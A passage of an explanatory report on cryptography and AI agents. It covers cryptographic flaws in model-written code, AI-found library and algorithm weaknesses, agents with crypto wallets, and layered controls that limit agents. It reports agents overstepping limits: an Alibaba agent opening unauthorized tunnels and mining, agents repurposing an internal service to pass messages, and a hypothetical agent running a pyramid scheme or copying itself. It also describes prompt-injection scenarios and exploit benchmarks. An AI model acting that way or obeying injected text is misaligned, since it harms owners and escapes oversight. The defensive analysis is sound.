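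A narrow tool can't exchange data with an older system that uses a different method, and a bug in it affects every agent that relies on it. Like a hardware keystore, it also can't verify that the owner wanted a request, so an attacker could trick the agent into encrypting the owner's files for ransom.

### Errors in code that models write

Agents also write programs that other people will use to encrypt data. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on twelve Java programming tasks, such as encrypting data, turning a password into a key, and checking a website's certificate. Each task had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required part of Java's security library. An automatic checker and one of the researchers then looked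 for 13 known types of misuse, such as predictable keys and broken hash functions.

Of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs, 373 (36.6%) contained at least one misuse. Llama's rate was 58.5%. GPT-5.5 made no detected errors in public-key encryption, signatures or random numbers, but it often failed at deriving keys, storing them and setting up secure connections. These tasks involve decisions that a request usually doesn't mention, such as how to protect a password or whether to verify the other computer's identity.

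The 36.6% figure is for first drafts. Lu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and did not let it test or revise its code, which a coding agent can normally do. An agent would probably correct more of its errors, but only if its tools can detect them. Elsayed and colleagues ran CodeQL, a general-purpose code scanner, on 56 programs that compiled. It raised two alarms, both false, and missed two critical flaws that a specialised checker found.

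When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to write secure, modern code, its misuse rate fell by 18.9 percentage points. Adding relevant documentation and examples instead brought the rate as low as 5.6%. When the prompt described common mistakes, GPT-5.5 made none of them in 1,016 valid programs. But the researchers scored the programs on those same mistakes, so the result gives little idea of how well the model would avoid others.

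*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for secure code made little difference. The study gave seven models 150 Python tasks, each in a version that encouraged unsafe shortcuts, a neutral version and a version that demanded good practice. The models produced flawed code in 74.2% of attempts with the neutral version and 71.7% with the version that demanded good practice. They often avoided the mistake the request warned against but made a different one. Across all three versions, individual models' rates of flawed code ranged from 56% to 89%.

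These rates are probably less reliable than those for Java. GPT-4o did the scoring, and it was about 86% accurate on a sample of 210 programs that people checked. It also looked for 58 types of flaw, some fairly minor, such as keeping a password in memory for too long. The small model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had the lowest rate and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, perhaps because longer programs give a reviewer more to flag.

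In the Rust study, 57% of the programs that compiled were vulnerable, nearly all because of poor error handling, which could let an attacker crash a program. Only two of the 56 programs had critical flaws. Human programmers often make cryptographic mistakes too. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier research that found misuse in 88% of 11,748 Android apps. None of these studies gave people the same tasks, so they don't show whether models do better or worse.

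### Flaws that AI has found in cryptographic libraries

AI can also find mistakes people have left in cryptographic code. The best-documented example is OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the internet uses for secure connections. AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, claims that its system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities OpenSSL announced in January 2026, some of which had been in the code for decades. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort also credits the system with finding five of the seven announced in April and three of the four from September 2025.

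AISLE's post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) says that people choose the targets and review important fixes but leave the search to the AI system. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* supports at least part of the claim in the title, crediting AISLE's researchers and a researcher from another company with finding one of the January flaws. Finding all 12 announced flaws is impressive, but it doesn't show how many remain.

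Most of these flaws had little to do with encryption itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* lists mainly memory errors and crashes, which could occur in any program that reads complicated files. One flaw, however, was an error in how OpenSSL encrypted data in a particular mode on certain hardware.

### Has AI broken the mathematics?

The OpenSSL flaws are implementation flaws, mistakes programmers made when they turned a sound algorithm into code, and a patch can fix them. A mathematical flaw is in the algorithm itself, so even a perfect implementation has it, and users may have to switch to a different algorithm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries and has since found mathematical weaknesses too.

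HAWK is a proposed signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of the methods now in use. It had passed two rounds of expert review for a NIST competition when a group of Claude agents, with mathematical software and access to published research, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no deployed system uses HAWK.

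The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and Claude made an attack on a weakened seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impossible in practice because the key's owner would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Claude found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

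On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an internal research version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist such computers. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

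The attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that it is also much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it does not affect RSA, an older and very common method that social media rumours had claimed was broken.

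However, the result lowers Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of mathematical problem both standards rely on. The review group expects other researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they could ever make it practical. When Martin wrote, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. A computer had verified them in a formal language, but only AI models had checked that the formal statements matched those in the papers.

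Two days after the release, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately called the threat "significant". A security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* sees no contradiction between the two statements, because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. More than one company had made disclosures, so Anthropic's papers may not be the only findings involved. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

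The review group advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods, combine methods based on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace. A narrow encryption tool would help with replacement because its owner could change the algorithm in one place, instead of searching for it in every program an agent has written.

### Agents that read encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt their messages, so the company that carries the messages sees only ciphertext. Messaging apps such as Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp began to adopt it as the default around 2011, according to *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025). Before that, most services stored readable data, which hackers could steal, governments could demand and the services themselves could exploit.

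An assistant that summarises or replies to these messages has to read them after decryption. The plaintext then also exists in the model's input, and perhaps in the assistant's memory and logs. If the model runs on a company's servers, the same hackers, governments and businesses may again be able to read the messages.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, calls the deeper integration of agents into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services. The Star's *AI agents 'perilous' for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports her argument that a useful agent needs access to many apps with sensitive data, and that whatever it stores is at greater risk. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, she accepts that the encryption is still mathematically sound but argues that agents built into the operating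 system bypass it. Signal can protect messages in transit, but it can't necessarily stop the phone's own software from reading them once they arrive. Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, object that the companies developing these systems ultimately control them, which leaves users and app developers with little say.

OECD's *Signal President Warns of Agentic AI Privacy Risks* (2025) classed an early version of this warning as a hazard because it involved no actual harm. The OpenClaw leaks have since made the warning more concrete, because that agent's session records can contain private messages.

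One reply to Whittaker is that the model can run on the user's own phone, so the messages don't have to go to a company's server. This removes the largest new exposure, but malware on the phone could still read the assistant's stored copies. Prompt injection remains possible and could make an assistant that can send email forward private conversations. Phones can run only fairly small models, so an assistant may pass harder requests to a server.

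Confidential computing processes the messages in a protected part of the server whose memory the operator normally can't read. Before sending anything, the phone can require a hardware-signed statement of what software is running there. The user then relies less on the operator's promises, but has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software. A flaw in the chip or the software could expose the messages, and the protection doesn't control what the assistant does with its answer afterwards.

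Others argue that people should be free to share their own messages with an assistant. Consent matters, but it doesn't make the data safer, and a user may not understand how much the agent can read. If one member of a group chat turns on an assistant, it can read what everyone writes, including people who may not have agreed.

An assistant would expose the least information if it ran on the user's phone, read only the conversations the user selected and couldn't send anything out. But it would be much less useful than an agent that can book a restaurant after reading a chat about dinner. Encryption can also cause the opposite problem, because the people responsible for agents may be unable to read messages the agents encrypt to one another.

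## Why are cryptocurrency wallets a special case?

A cryptocurrency wallet uses a signing key, much like the one that signs a software release, but its signatures move money directly. To pay someone, the wallet signs a message that gives the amount and the recipient's address, a string of characters derived from the recipient's key. Computers across the network check the signature and add the payment to a shared ledger called a blockchain. They can confirm that the right key signed the message and that the funds exist, but not that the owner wanted the payment.

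Normally nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. A bank can often recover a payment sent to the wrong account because it controls its own records. No single body controls a blockchain, so the wallet's owner usually depends on the recipient to return the money. A hardware keystore protects the key from theft but doesn't prevent mistaken payments.

Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds and pay them out according to rules in their code. An agent with a wallet can use other people's contracts or publish its own.

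### Are the harms new?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that wallets create kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. Their argument rests on four properties of cryptocurrencies and smart contracts:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government can freeze an account or halt a payment.
- Immutability: nobody can change a payment or a contract's code after the network accepts it.
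- Pseudonymity: the ledger identifies people by address, not by name.
- Transactions without trust: a contract pays automatically when someone meets its conditions, so neither side has to rely on the other's honesty.

They derive three routes to harm from these properties: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their running example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme that runs on a smart contract.

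Autonomy here means that the agent's actions are hard to stop or undo. Nobody can remove the contract from the blockchain, so it may keep taking victims' money after the agent has stopped running. However, people ran pyramid schemes on blockchains before today's agents existed, and their contracts are just as hard to remove.

Anonymity makes it hard to trace the scheme to the agent, which could then start another. Criminals already hide behind addresses in the same way. But with agents, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a person or a program controls an address, which would make it hard to measure how much harm agents cause.

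Smart contracts help an agent recruit people because they pay automatically. An agent could publish a contract that offers a reward for a cyberattack, which might attract people who would never trust an anonymous employer to pay them. The contract needs a reliable way to verify that the attack took place. This idea also predates today's agents, as Juels and others described criminal contracts of this kind in 2016.

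All three are mostly old harms that cryptocurrency makes harder to stop. The comparison with ordinary money shows what cryptocurrency adds to the danger, not what agents add. Marino and Juels anticipate this objection and reply that agents can operate in large numbers, make errors, and seek money as a step towards some other goal. These differences could make the harms more common without making them a new kind of harm.

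The strongest candidate for a new harm is an agent that runs on a decentralised network and pays for its own computing. Police can arrest a human fraudster, but perhaps nobody could switch this agent off. Marino and Juels argue that developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, partly because an agent could use the money to buy computing power and copy itself.

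### Three incidents and their original accounts

The current (2026) version of the paper opens with three real incidents. None involved an agent that nobody could switch off, and the paper's summaries differ from the original accounts.

According to Marino and Juels, an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. But the agent's owner, Pash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that a stranger on Twitter had asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, and that the agent bought about $300 worth of another token to send. SolanaFloor reports that the agent's post gave the intended sum as $4, possibly because the agent confused SOL with dollars.

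Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000 and let it spend the money as it liked. Someone then created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply. The mistake began when a software error made the agent's session unusable. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it learned that it had been giving tokens to people who begged for money, but not that it already held a large number of them. After buying the $300 worth, it checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed they were all from the new purchase and sent them all.

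SolanaFloor valued the tokens at about $441,000 at the time, but the recipient sold them for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Marino and Juels also write that the price of SOL rose by 32%, while Pash and SolanaFloor describe a rise in the Lobstar token.

AIxbt, an agent that analyses cryptocurrency markets, lost its money to an attacker in what Marino and Juels call a command injection attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records an alleged theft of 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth about $106,200. On 18 March 2025, the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two fraudulent prompts.

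The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* reports that the developer, known as 0rxbt, called the attack a "dashboard access hack". The article mentions command injection only as a possibility, because nobody had yet published a detailed technical account. If the developer is right, the attacker used the owner's controls, as a stranger could have done through an exposed OpenClaw panel, and teaching the agent to ignore suspicious posts would not have prevented the theft.

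The third incident involved mining, which means using computers to do calculations that a blockchain rewards with new coins. Marino and Juels write that an Alibaba agent opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, but *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper in which Alibaba's researchers disclosed the behaviour, reports the tunnel and the mining as separate findings. When the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers, the researchers first suspected a break-in or a configuration error. But the alerts coincided with times when the agent was running code, and its logs showed that it had started the connections itself, which none of its tasks called for.

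The Alibaba paper doesn't say how much cryptocurrency was mined or whose wallet would have received it, so the incident isn't evidence that an agent acquired money of its own. The agent used its owner's hardware without permission during reinforcement learning, so the case is more like the training accidents with other tools than the misuse of a wallet.

Only Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost funds from a wallet. The losses were costly because the transfers could not be reversed and neither wallet had a limit low enough to stop them. Neither loss depended on a contract that recruits helpers or on hiding the agent's identity.

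### How well agents exploit smart contracts

An agent can also take money from other people's smart contracts. A contract's code and balance are often public, and a successful exploit pays the attacker immediately. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Halborn, which saw signs that someone had used a language model in the 2025 attack on Balancer. The attack cost over $120 million. It isn't clear from those signs how much the model contributed.

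*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past attacks and used 200 of them to measure how well agents write exploits. Each agent had 30 minutes to attack a simulated copy of the blockchain from around the time of the real attack. Its score was the money it took as a share of what the original attacker took, capped at 100%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on average and took $57.4 million in simulated funds. Running it cost $2.39 per contract, or about $478 for all 200.

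The researchers gave the agents a lot of help by telling them which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, and by switching off the models' safety filters where they could. When GPT-5.5 had to find the flaw itself, it correctly identified the function and type in only 37.5% of cases. The models may also have read about some of the older attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had an exploit score of 44.9% on attacks before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. The total of $57.4 million probably depends on a few large cases, because the median attack in the full collection took $49,000 while the mean was $2.1 million.

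In an earlier test without hints, by contrast, no agent produced a profitable exploit. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran five agents on each of 22 attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested, for a total of 110 combinations. However, the best agent in a separate detection test found 65% of the flaws.

Newer models may have closed much of that gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in all 12 contracts in a test, taking $35 million in simulated funds. But 12 is a small sample, the model had eight tries at each contract, and Anthropic was testing its own model.

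All these contracts had already suffered a real attack, so the results don't show what an attacker would earn by searching at random. In October 2025, Anthropic ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, for a profit of $218. Cheaper or more capable models could change that profit considerably.

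Contracts are harder to defend when their code cannot be changed. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection used a design that lets the owner replace the code. Huang and colleagues could test patches for 94 of them, and GPT-5.5's patches blocked the attack without breaking normal use in 23.4% of those cases.

### When people can still intervene

Marino and Juels acknowledge that the four properties have gaps. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow money from one address to another. SolanaFloor used the public ledger to show that the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes. People often convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange, and many exchanges check their customers' identities, which can connect an address to a name.

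Companies that issue stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) can often freeze or confiscate them. In an emergency, a network's users can also agree to undo past transactions, as Ethereum's users have done at least once.

These powers undermine the claim that nobody can stop a harmful agent, but they have limits. Criminals can choose exchanges with weak identity checks, or use services that mix many people's payments to hide where the money came from. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. An issuer also has to freeze stablecoins before the thief swaps them for something else.

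Tracing a payment doesn't return the funds. The ledger showed exactly where Lobstar Wilde's tokens went, but that didn't reverse the transfer, and the recipient hadn't stolen them.

### Limiting what a wallet can lose

It is therefore much better to limit payments before they happen. The simplest way is a spending cap. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, give a formula for the largest possible loss under a cap. They studied bridges, which are services that move tokens between blockchains, but the same arithmetic applies to a wallet:

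loss ≤ min(V, C + r × t)

V is the wallet's total value, C is the starting allowance, r is the rate at which it refills, and t is the time until someone notices the problem and stops it. With a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day, an attacker stopped after one hour could take at most about $1.04 million.

Suppose Lobstar Wilde's wallet had allowed $500 per transfer and $1,000 a day, with the allowance resetting at midnight.

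| What happens | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to send all the tokens in one transfer, as it did | $0, because the wallet refuses |
| The agent splits the gift into smaller transfers on the same day | $1,000, in two transfers |
| The agent sends the maximum just before and just after midnight | $2,000 |
| The agent sends the maximum every day for seven days before anyone notices | $7,000 |

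Even the $1,000 loss is only about 0.2% of the $450,000 the agent sent. At $1,000 a day, giving away all the tokens would take 450 days.

The cap has to cover every asset in the wallet. A cap on SOL alone would not have stopped this transfer, because the agent sent a different token. The wallet also needs a reliable price for each token. Both $441,000 and $40,000 are far above the $500 limit, but an attacker might be able to get around a cap by manipulating the price of a little-traded token. If the agent can change the cap or use the key directly, the largest loss is again V, the value of everything in the wallet.

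Putting only a small sum in the wallet doesn't limit losses to that sum, because anyone can send assets to the wallet's address. Pash put in $50,000, but the agent gave away tokens worth about nine times as much. Caps can also block payments the owner wants. Later that day, the agent paid at least three strangers $500 each for small tasks, and the daily cap would have stopped the third payment.

The owner can also restrict the wallet to recipients they have approved, which suits an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. This restriction might have protected AIxbt, unless the attacker could change the list of approved recipients from the dashboard. But it would have defeated the purpose of Lobstar Wilde, which gave money to strangers.

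A delay lets the owner cancel a payment, but only if they see an alert in time. Pash learned of the transfer from people who contacted him afterwards, and the attack on AIxbt began at 2 a.m. UTC. Changes to the controls need a delay too. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that in four of the seven bridge thefts with known timing, the attackers took the money within an hour of changing, for example, the bridge's owner or approved signers.

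A multi-signature wallet requires several keys to approve a payment. If the agent holds one key and its owner holds another, the agent can propose a payment but can't complete it alone. The keys have to be under independent control, because copies of the same agent might all approve the same mistake. Attackers emptied the Ronin bridge, which required five of nine signatures, after stealing five keys.

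People can also approve malicious transactions by mistake. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) describes how staff approved and signed a transaction that contained hidden malicious code. The code gave the attacker control of an exchange's wallet, and the attacker stole an estimated $1.4 billion from it.

Ahmadvand and colleagues estimated the value of caps by modelling 72 bridge hacks that had cost $3.52 billion in total. With a cap and an emergency stop on every route out of the bridge, the estimated losses fell to $123 million. They assumed that attackers can't remove either control, and they didn't include wallets that agents operate.

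An owner can combine these controls so that the agent spends freely up to the cap, while larger payments require a delay and the owner's signature. With this setup, the agent would have needed Pash's approval to send 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for $320.

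## How can an agent be kept to authorised tools, targets and actions?

A spending cap limits what a wallet can lose even if the agent makes a mistake. Owners can limit an agent's other tools similarly, with software rules that the agent can't change. One rule rarely covers everything that could go wrong, so it is better to combine several layers.

Suppose a maintainer asks the maintenance agent to fix a flaw that a stranger has reported, and the report contains hidden text telling the agent to install an extra package and send the project's access tokens to an outside address. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives a similar example, in which text in a repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the model a weak defence by themselves, so the layers below have to work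 even if the agent tries to do what the hidden text says.

### The agent's own identity

Before the agent starts, the system has to establish which agent is acting and for whom. The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand over a person's password, and NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that this has become common. The agent can then do everything that person can do, and the records don't show which of them acted.

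ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend that the organisation keep a register of approved agents, compare it from time to time with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

The agent also has to show that it is working for the maintainer on this task. In OpenAI's design, the maintainer's request creates a task token tied to the agent, the maintainer and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. For example, one credential might let the agent read the library's code for ten minutes. By contrast, an ordinary API key doesn't prove who is using it and often gives access to the whole service.

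As with separate signing keys, the maintainer can revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else's. But the hidden text works just as well on an agent that has identified itself correctly. ASD's ACSC describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the records, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, so the company is slow to notice.

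### Permitted tools and a gateway

The next layer is an allow list, which names the tools and versions the agent may use. The system refuses everything else. The list should also restrict the inputs to each tool, because a single service can offer both harmless and dangerous actions. In OpenAI's example of a ticket system, searching for a ticket carries much less risk than changing records or administering the service. The scanner might accept only the library's own code as a target, and the repository tool might let the agent propose a change but not add it to the official version.

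A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and enforces the list. It compares each call with the task's scope and the current policy, then forwards or refuses it. Checking permissions only when the agent starts is unsafe. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer support system checks permissions at start-up and stores the result. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can use sensitive account functions because the system still relies on the stored result.

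In the library example, the gateway would block the agent from installing the extra package. But if the hidden text led the agent to put a subtle flaw in the patch, the gateway would not detect it, because the call to the file editor would look like any other.

A second model can check for such problems, but OpenAI advises never relying on that model alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

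### A network that reaches only approved addresses

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. When the agent tests its patch, the code it runs can open its own connections. The test machine's network should therefore allow connections only to approved addresses, such as the project's repository and a store of reviewed packages. A program that tried to send the access tokens to the attacker's server would then fail. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can get around higher-level controls.

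Network controls can't determine whether data sent to an approved address should go there. The agent could paste a token into a public comment on the bug report, and the repository would accept it as normal traffic. At OpenAI, agents turned an internal package service they were allowed to use into a message board. Network controls therefore work best if the agent never has the tokens.

### Human approval

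Some actions are so hard to reverse that a person should approve them first. For the library, these are adding code to the official version and signing a release. ASD's ACSC advises that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that could decide for itself might skip approval when it mattered most.

The person also needs to know what they are approving. If the request is just to use the repository service, the maintainer learns almost nothing from it. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. For example, the maintainer might see the exact lines of the patch and a note that the release will go to every user.

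Approval can prevent a release that the maintainer doesn't want, but it can't undo earlier harm. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. If a person has to approve the reply, the agent can't send it alone, but it has already read the records and may be able to disclose them some other way.

### A log the agent cannot change

The gateway should record every call, including the ones it refuses. OpenAI recommends that each record include at least the person who started the work, the agent, the task, the action and its destination, any approval, and the result. It also recommends removing sensitive content where possible, because attackers could target a complete record of what an agent read.

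The agent should not have permission to write to the log. ASD's ACSC also recommends holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In the agencies' example of the patching agent, this would have given someone a chance to save the firewall logs.

Software can make later changes to a log detectable by including in each record a hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 51. The owner should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, so that an intruder can't recalculate the whole chain without being detected.

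This makes it hard to conceal what the agent did, but doesn't prevent the agent from doing it. The chain also doesn't show unrecorded actions. Someone who notices a problem has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid elsewhere, while revoking them may not stop work already under way.

### The policy for the maintenance agent

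The maintainer's rules for this task might look like this.

| Tool | Target | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository reader | The library's code and bug reports | Read only | None |
| Scanner | A copy of the library's code | No scans of other computers | None |
| File editor | A working copy | May add tests but not delete them | None |
| Test runner | An isolated test machine | Reviewed packages and approved addresses only | None |
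| Repository service | The official version | May propose a change but not add it | Maintainer, for the exact patch |
| Signing service | The release file | One signature | Maintainer, for the exact file |
| Any other tool | None | Refused | Maintainer must change the policy |

OpenAI suggests judging such a policy by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can do before someone else has to make a decision. Under these rules, the hidden text could waste the agent's time or lead it to propose a harmful patch, but the agent couldn't publish the patch without the maintainer's approval.

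### Making a penetration test's scope checkable

The maintainer already controls everything in this policy. A penetration test is harder to limit because the agent attacks someone else's systems, and the tester and client have to agree on which ones. They usually record this in a document written for people, which an agent might misread. The tester might also leave something out of the agent's instructions, as happened in Anthropic's exercises.

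The client can instead sign a file that software can read. The file might allow the agent to scan and exploit shop.example for two weeks in March, but forbid anything that could take the site offline. The gateway checks each call against the file and refuses any whose target, action or date falls outside it, so enforcement doesn't rely on the agent understanding the scope.

A signature on the file doesn't show that the client controls the systems it lists. The client may have mistyped an address or be lying. For a website, the testing company can check by generating a long random code and asking the client to publish it in the domain's DNS records, the public records that other computers use to find the domain. Normally only someone who controls the domain can change these records. The testing software looks up the code and adds the domain to the scope if the code matches. Organisations that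 issue security certificates for websites already use this kind of check.

The check would probably have prevented the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Nobody running the exercise could have put the code in the real company's DNS records, so a gateway would have blocked Claude from attacking it.

Proof that a client controls a domain can support a signed authorisation but can't replace it. The domain may point to a server that the client rents and shares with other customers, and an employee who can edit DNS records may lack the authority to order an attack on their employer. The domain can also point somewhere new the day after the check, so the gateway should look up the address again before each call and compare it with a list of addresses that the test may touch.

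Permission also doesn't extend to the client's suppliers. The shop may use an outside company to take payments and another to store its files. It can consent to attacks on its own systems, but not on those of the payment company, which has other customers to protect. If the agent finds a password for the payment service on the shop's server, it still doesn't have permission to attack the service. Even an address that seems to belong to the shop, such as files.shop.example, may lead to the storage company's computers.

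The gateway should treat each newly discovered system as out of scope until its owner has agreed to the test. This will make some tests less realistic, because real attackers often go through suppliers. If the client wants to test that route, the supplier must agree too.

### Tying credentials to a fixed set of tools

Policies like these assume that an agent's tools stay the same, but agents can pick up new tools while they run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is approved to write and test code and then adds a web browser from a marketplace. Its credentials usually remain valid, although it can now do much more than anyone approved.

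Zhou's March 2026 proposal ties an agent's credentials to its tools. Each agent has a certificate, a digitally signed document that names the agent, its model and the certificate's issuer, which can be a person, an organisation or another agent. The certificate also contains a hash computed from the complete list of tools, including each one's version, permissions and code. The hash fixes the agent's set of tools, much as registering a file's hash before signing fixes the file's contents.

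When the agent asks to use a credential, the system makes four checks:

1. It follows the signatures on the certificate back to an issuer it trusts.
2. It computes a hash of the agent's current tools and compares it with the one in the certificate.
3. It confirms that the agent's trust level is high enough for this credential.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If any check fails, the system refuses access. Adding the browser changes the hash, so the agent loses its credentials until someone approves the new list. Replacing a tool's code has the same effect, even if the tool keeps its name and version. New messages from the user don't affect the hash, so ordinary work can continue. An agent can create helpers, but it can't give them a higher trust level than its own.

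#### How well it worked

Zhou tested the design on five cooperating agents that used Claude models for research and writing. The system detected all seven attacks, including adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and editing the log. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.3%. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run that took about a minute.

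Zhou compared the design with OAuth, a common system for delegating access, and OpenTelemetry, a standard way to record what software does. Neither detected any of the attacks, but neither is designed to detect changes to an agent's tools. Zhou also chose the attacks, and most broke a rule that the new system checks directly. The result is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but an attacker would look for a way around them.

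In the seventh attack, unlike the others, the agent's certificate and tools were in order, but it secretly returned text an attacker had written. The system caught this by rerunning the declared model on the same input and comparing the answers. How well this works depends heavily on the model. With randomness set as low as possible, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched almost perfectly, averaging 0.987 out of 1. Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169, so an honest agent using it could look suspicious.

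#### What it assumes

The hash is most useful when the system can read a tool's code. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description, such as the name, version and expected inputs, so the supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

The hash can confirm that an agent has a command line, but not which commands the agent will run. Zhou recommends either running such tools in an isolated environment or monitoring them closely. Zhou also argues, without a full proof, that verifying everything such an agent does would take at least as much computing as the work itself.

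The design assumes that certificate issuers are honest and uncompromised. It also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. If a compromised agent computes the hash itself, it could submit the old list while using a new tool, so trusted software outside the agent should compute the hash.

Most importantly for the maintenance agent, if it uses its existing tools to obey hidden text in a bug report, the hashes still match because the tools haven't changed. Zhou's log can help investigators find where the malicious text entered, but only afterwards. The proposal is a good defence against tools that change without approval, but other layers have to address the misuse of approved tools.

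### What governments and OpenAI recommend

The main government guidance comes from Australia's ASD ACSC and agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* dates it to May 2026, and OpenAI's guide followed in August. Both documents recommend separate identities for agents, narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, and controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

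They differ more on how much to let agents do. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems, and to consider whether a simpler solution would be safer. They prioritise containing risks and being able to undo mistakes over efficiency. On a strict reading of this advice, an agent that requests signatures for a widely used library shouldn't be in use yet.

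OpenAI is more willing than the agencies to give agents important work if independent controls limit the consequences. It suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding an agent's abilities as evidence accumulates that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it has a reason to prefer this approach, but its guide also gives more practical advice on turning a broad request into narrow credentials. The agencies cover more topics, including testing and training, but give less help deciding which of their many recommendations to adopt first. Neither document reports tests of how much its recommendations reduce harm.

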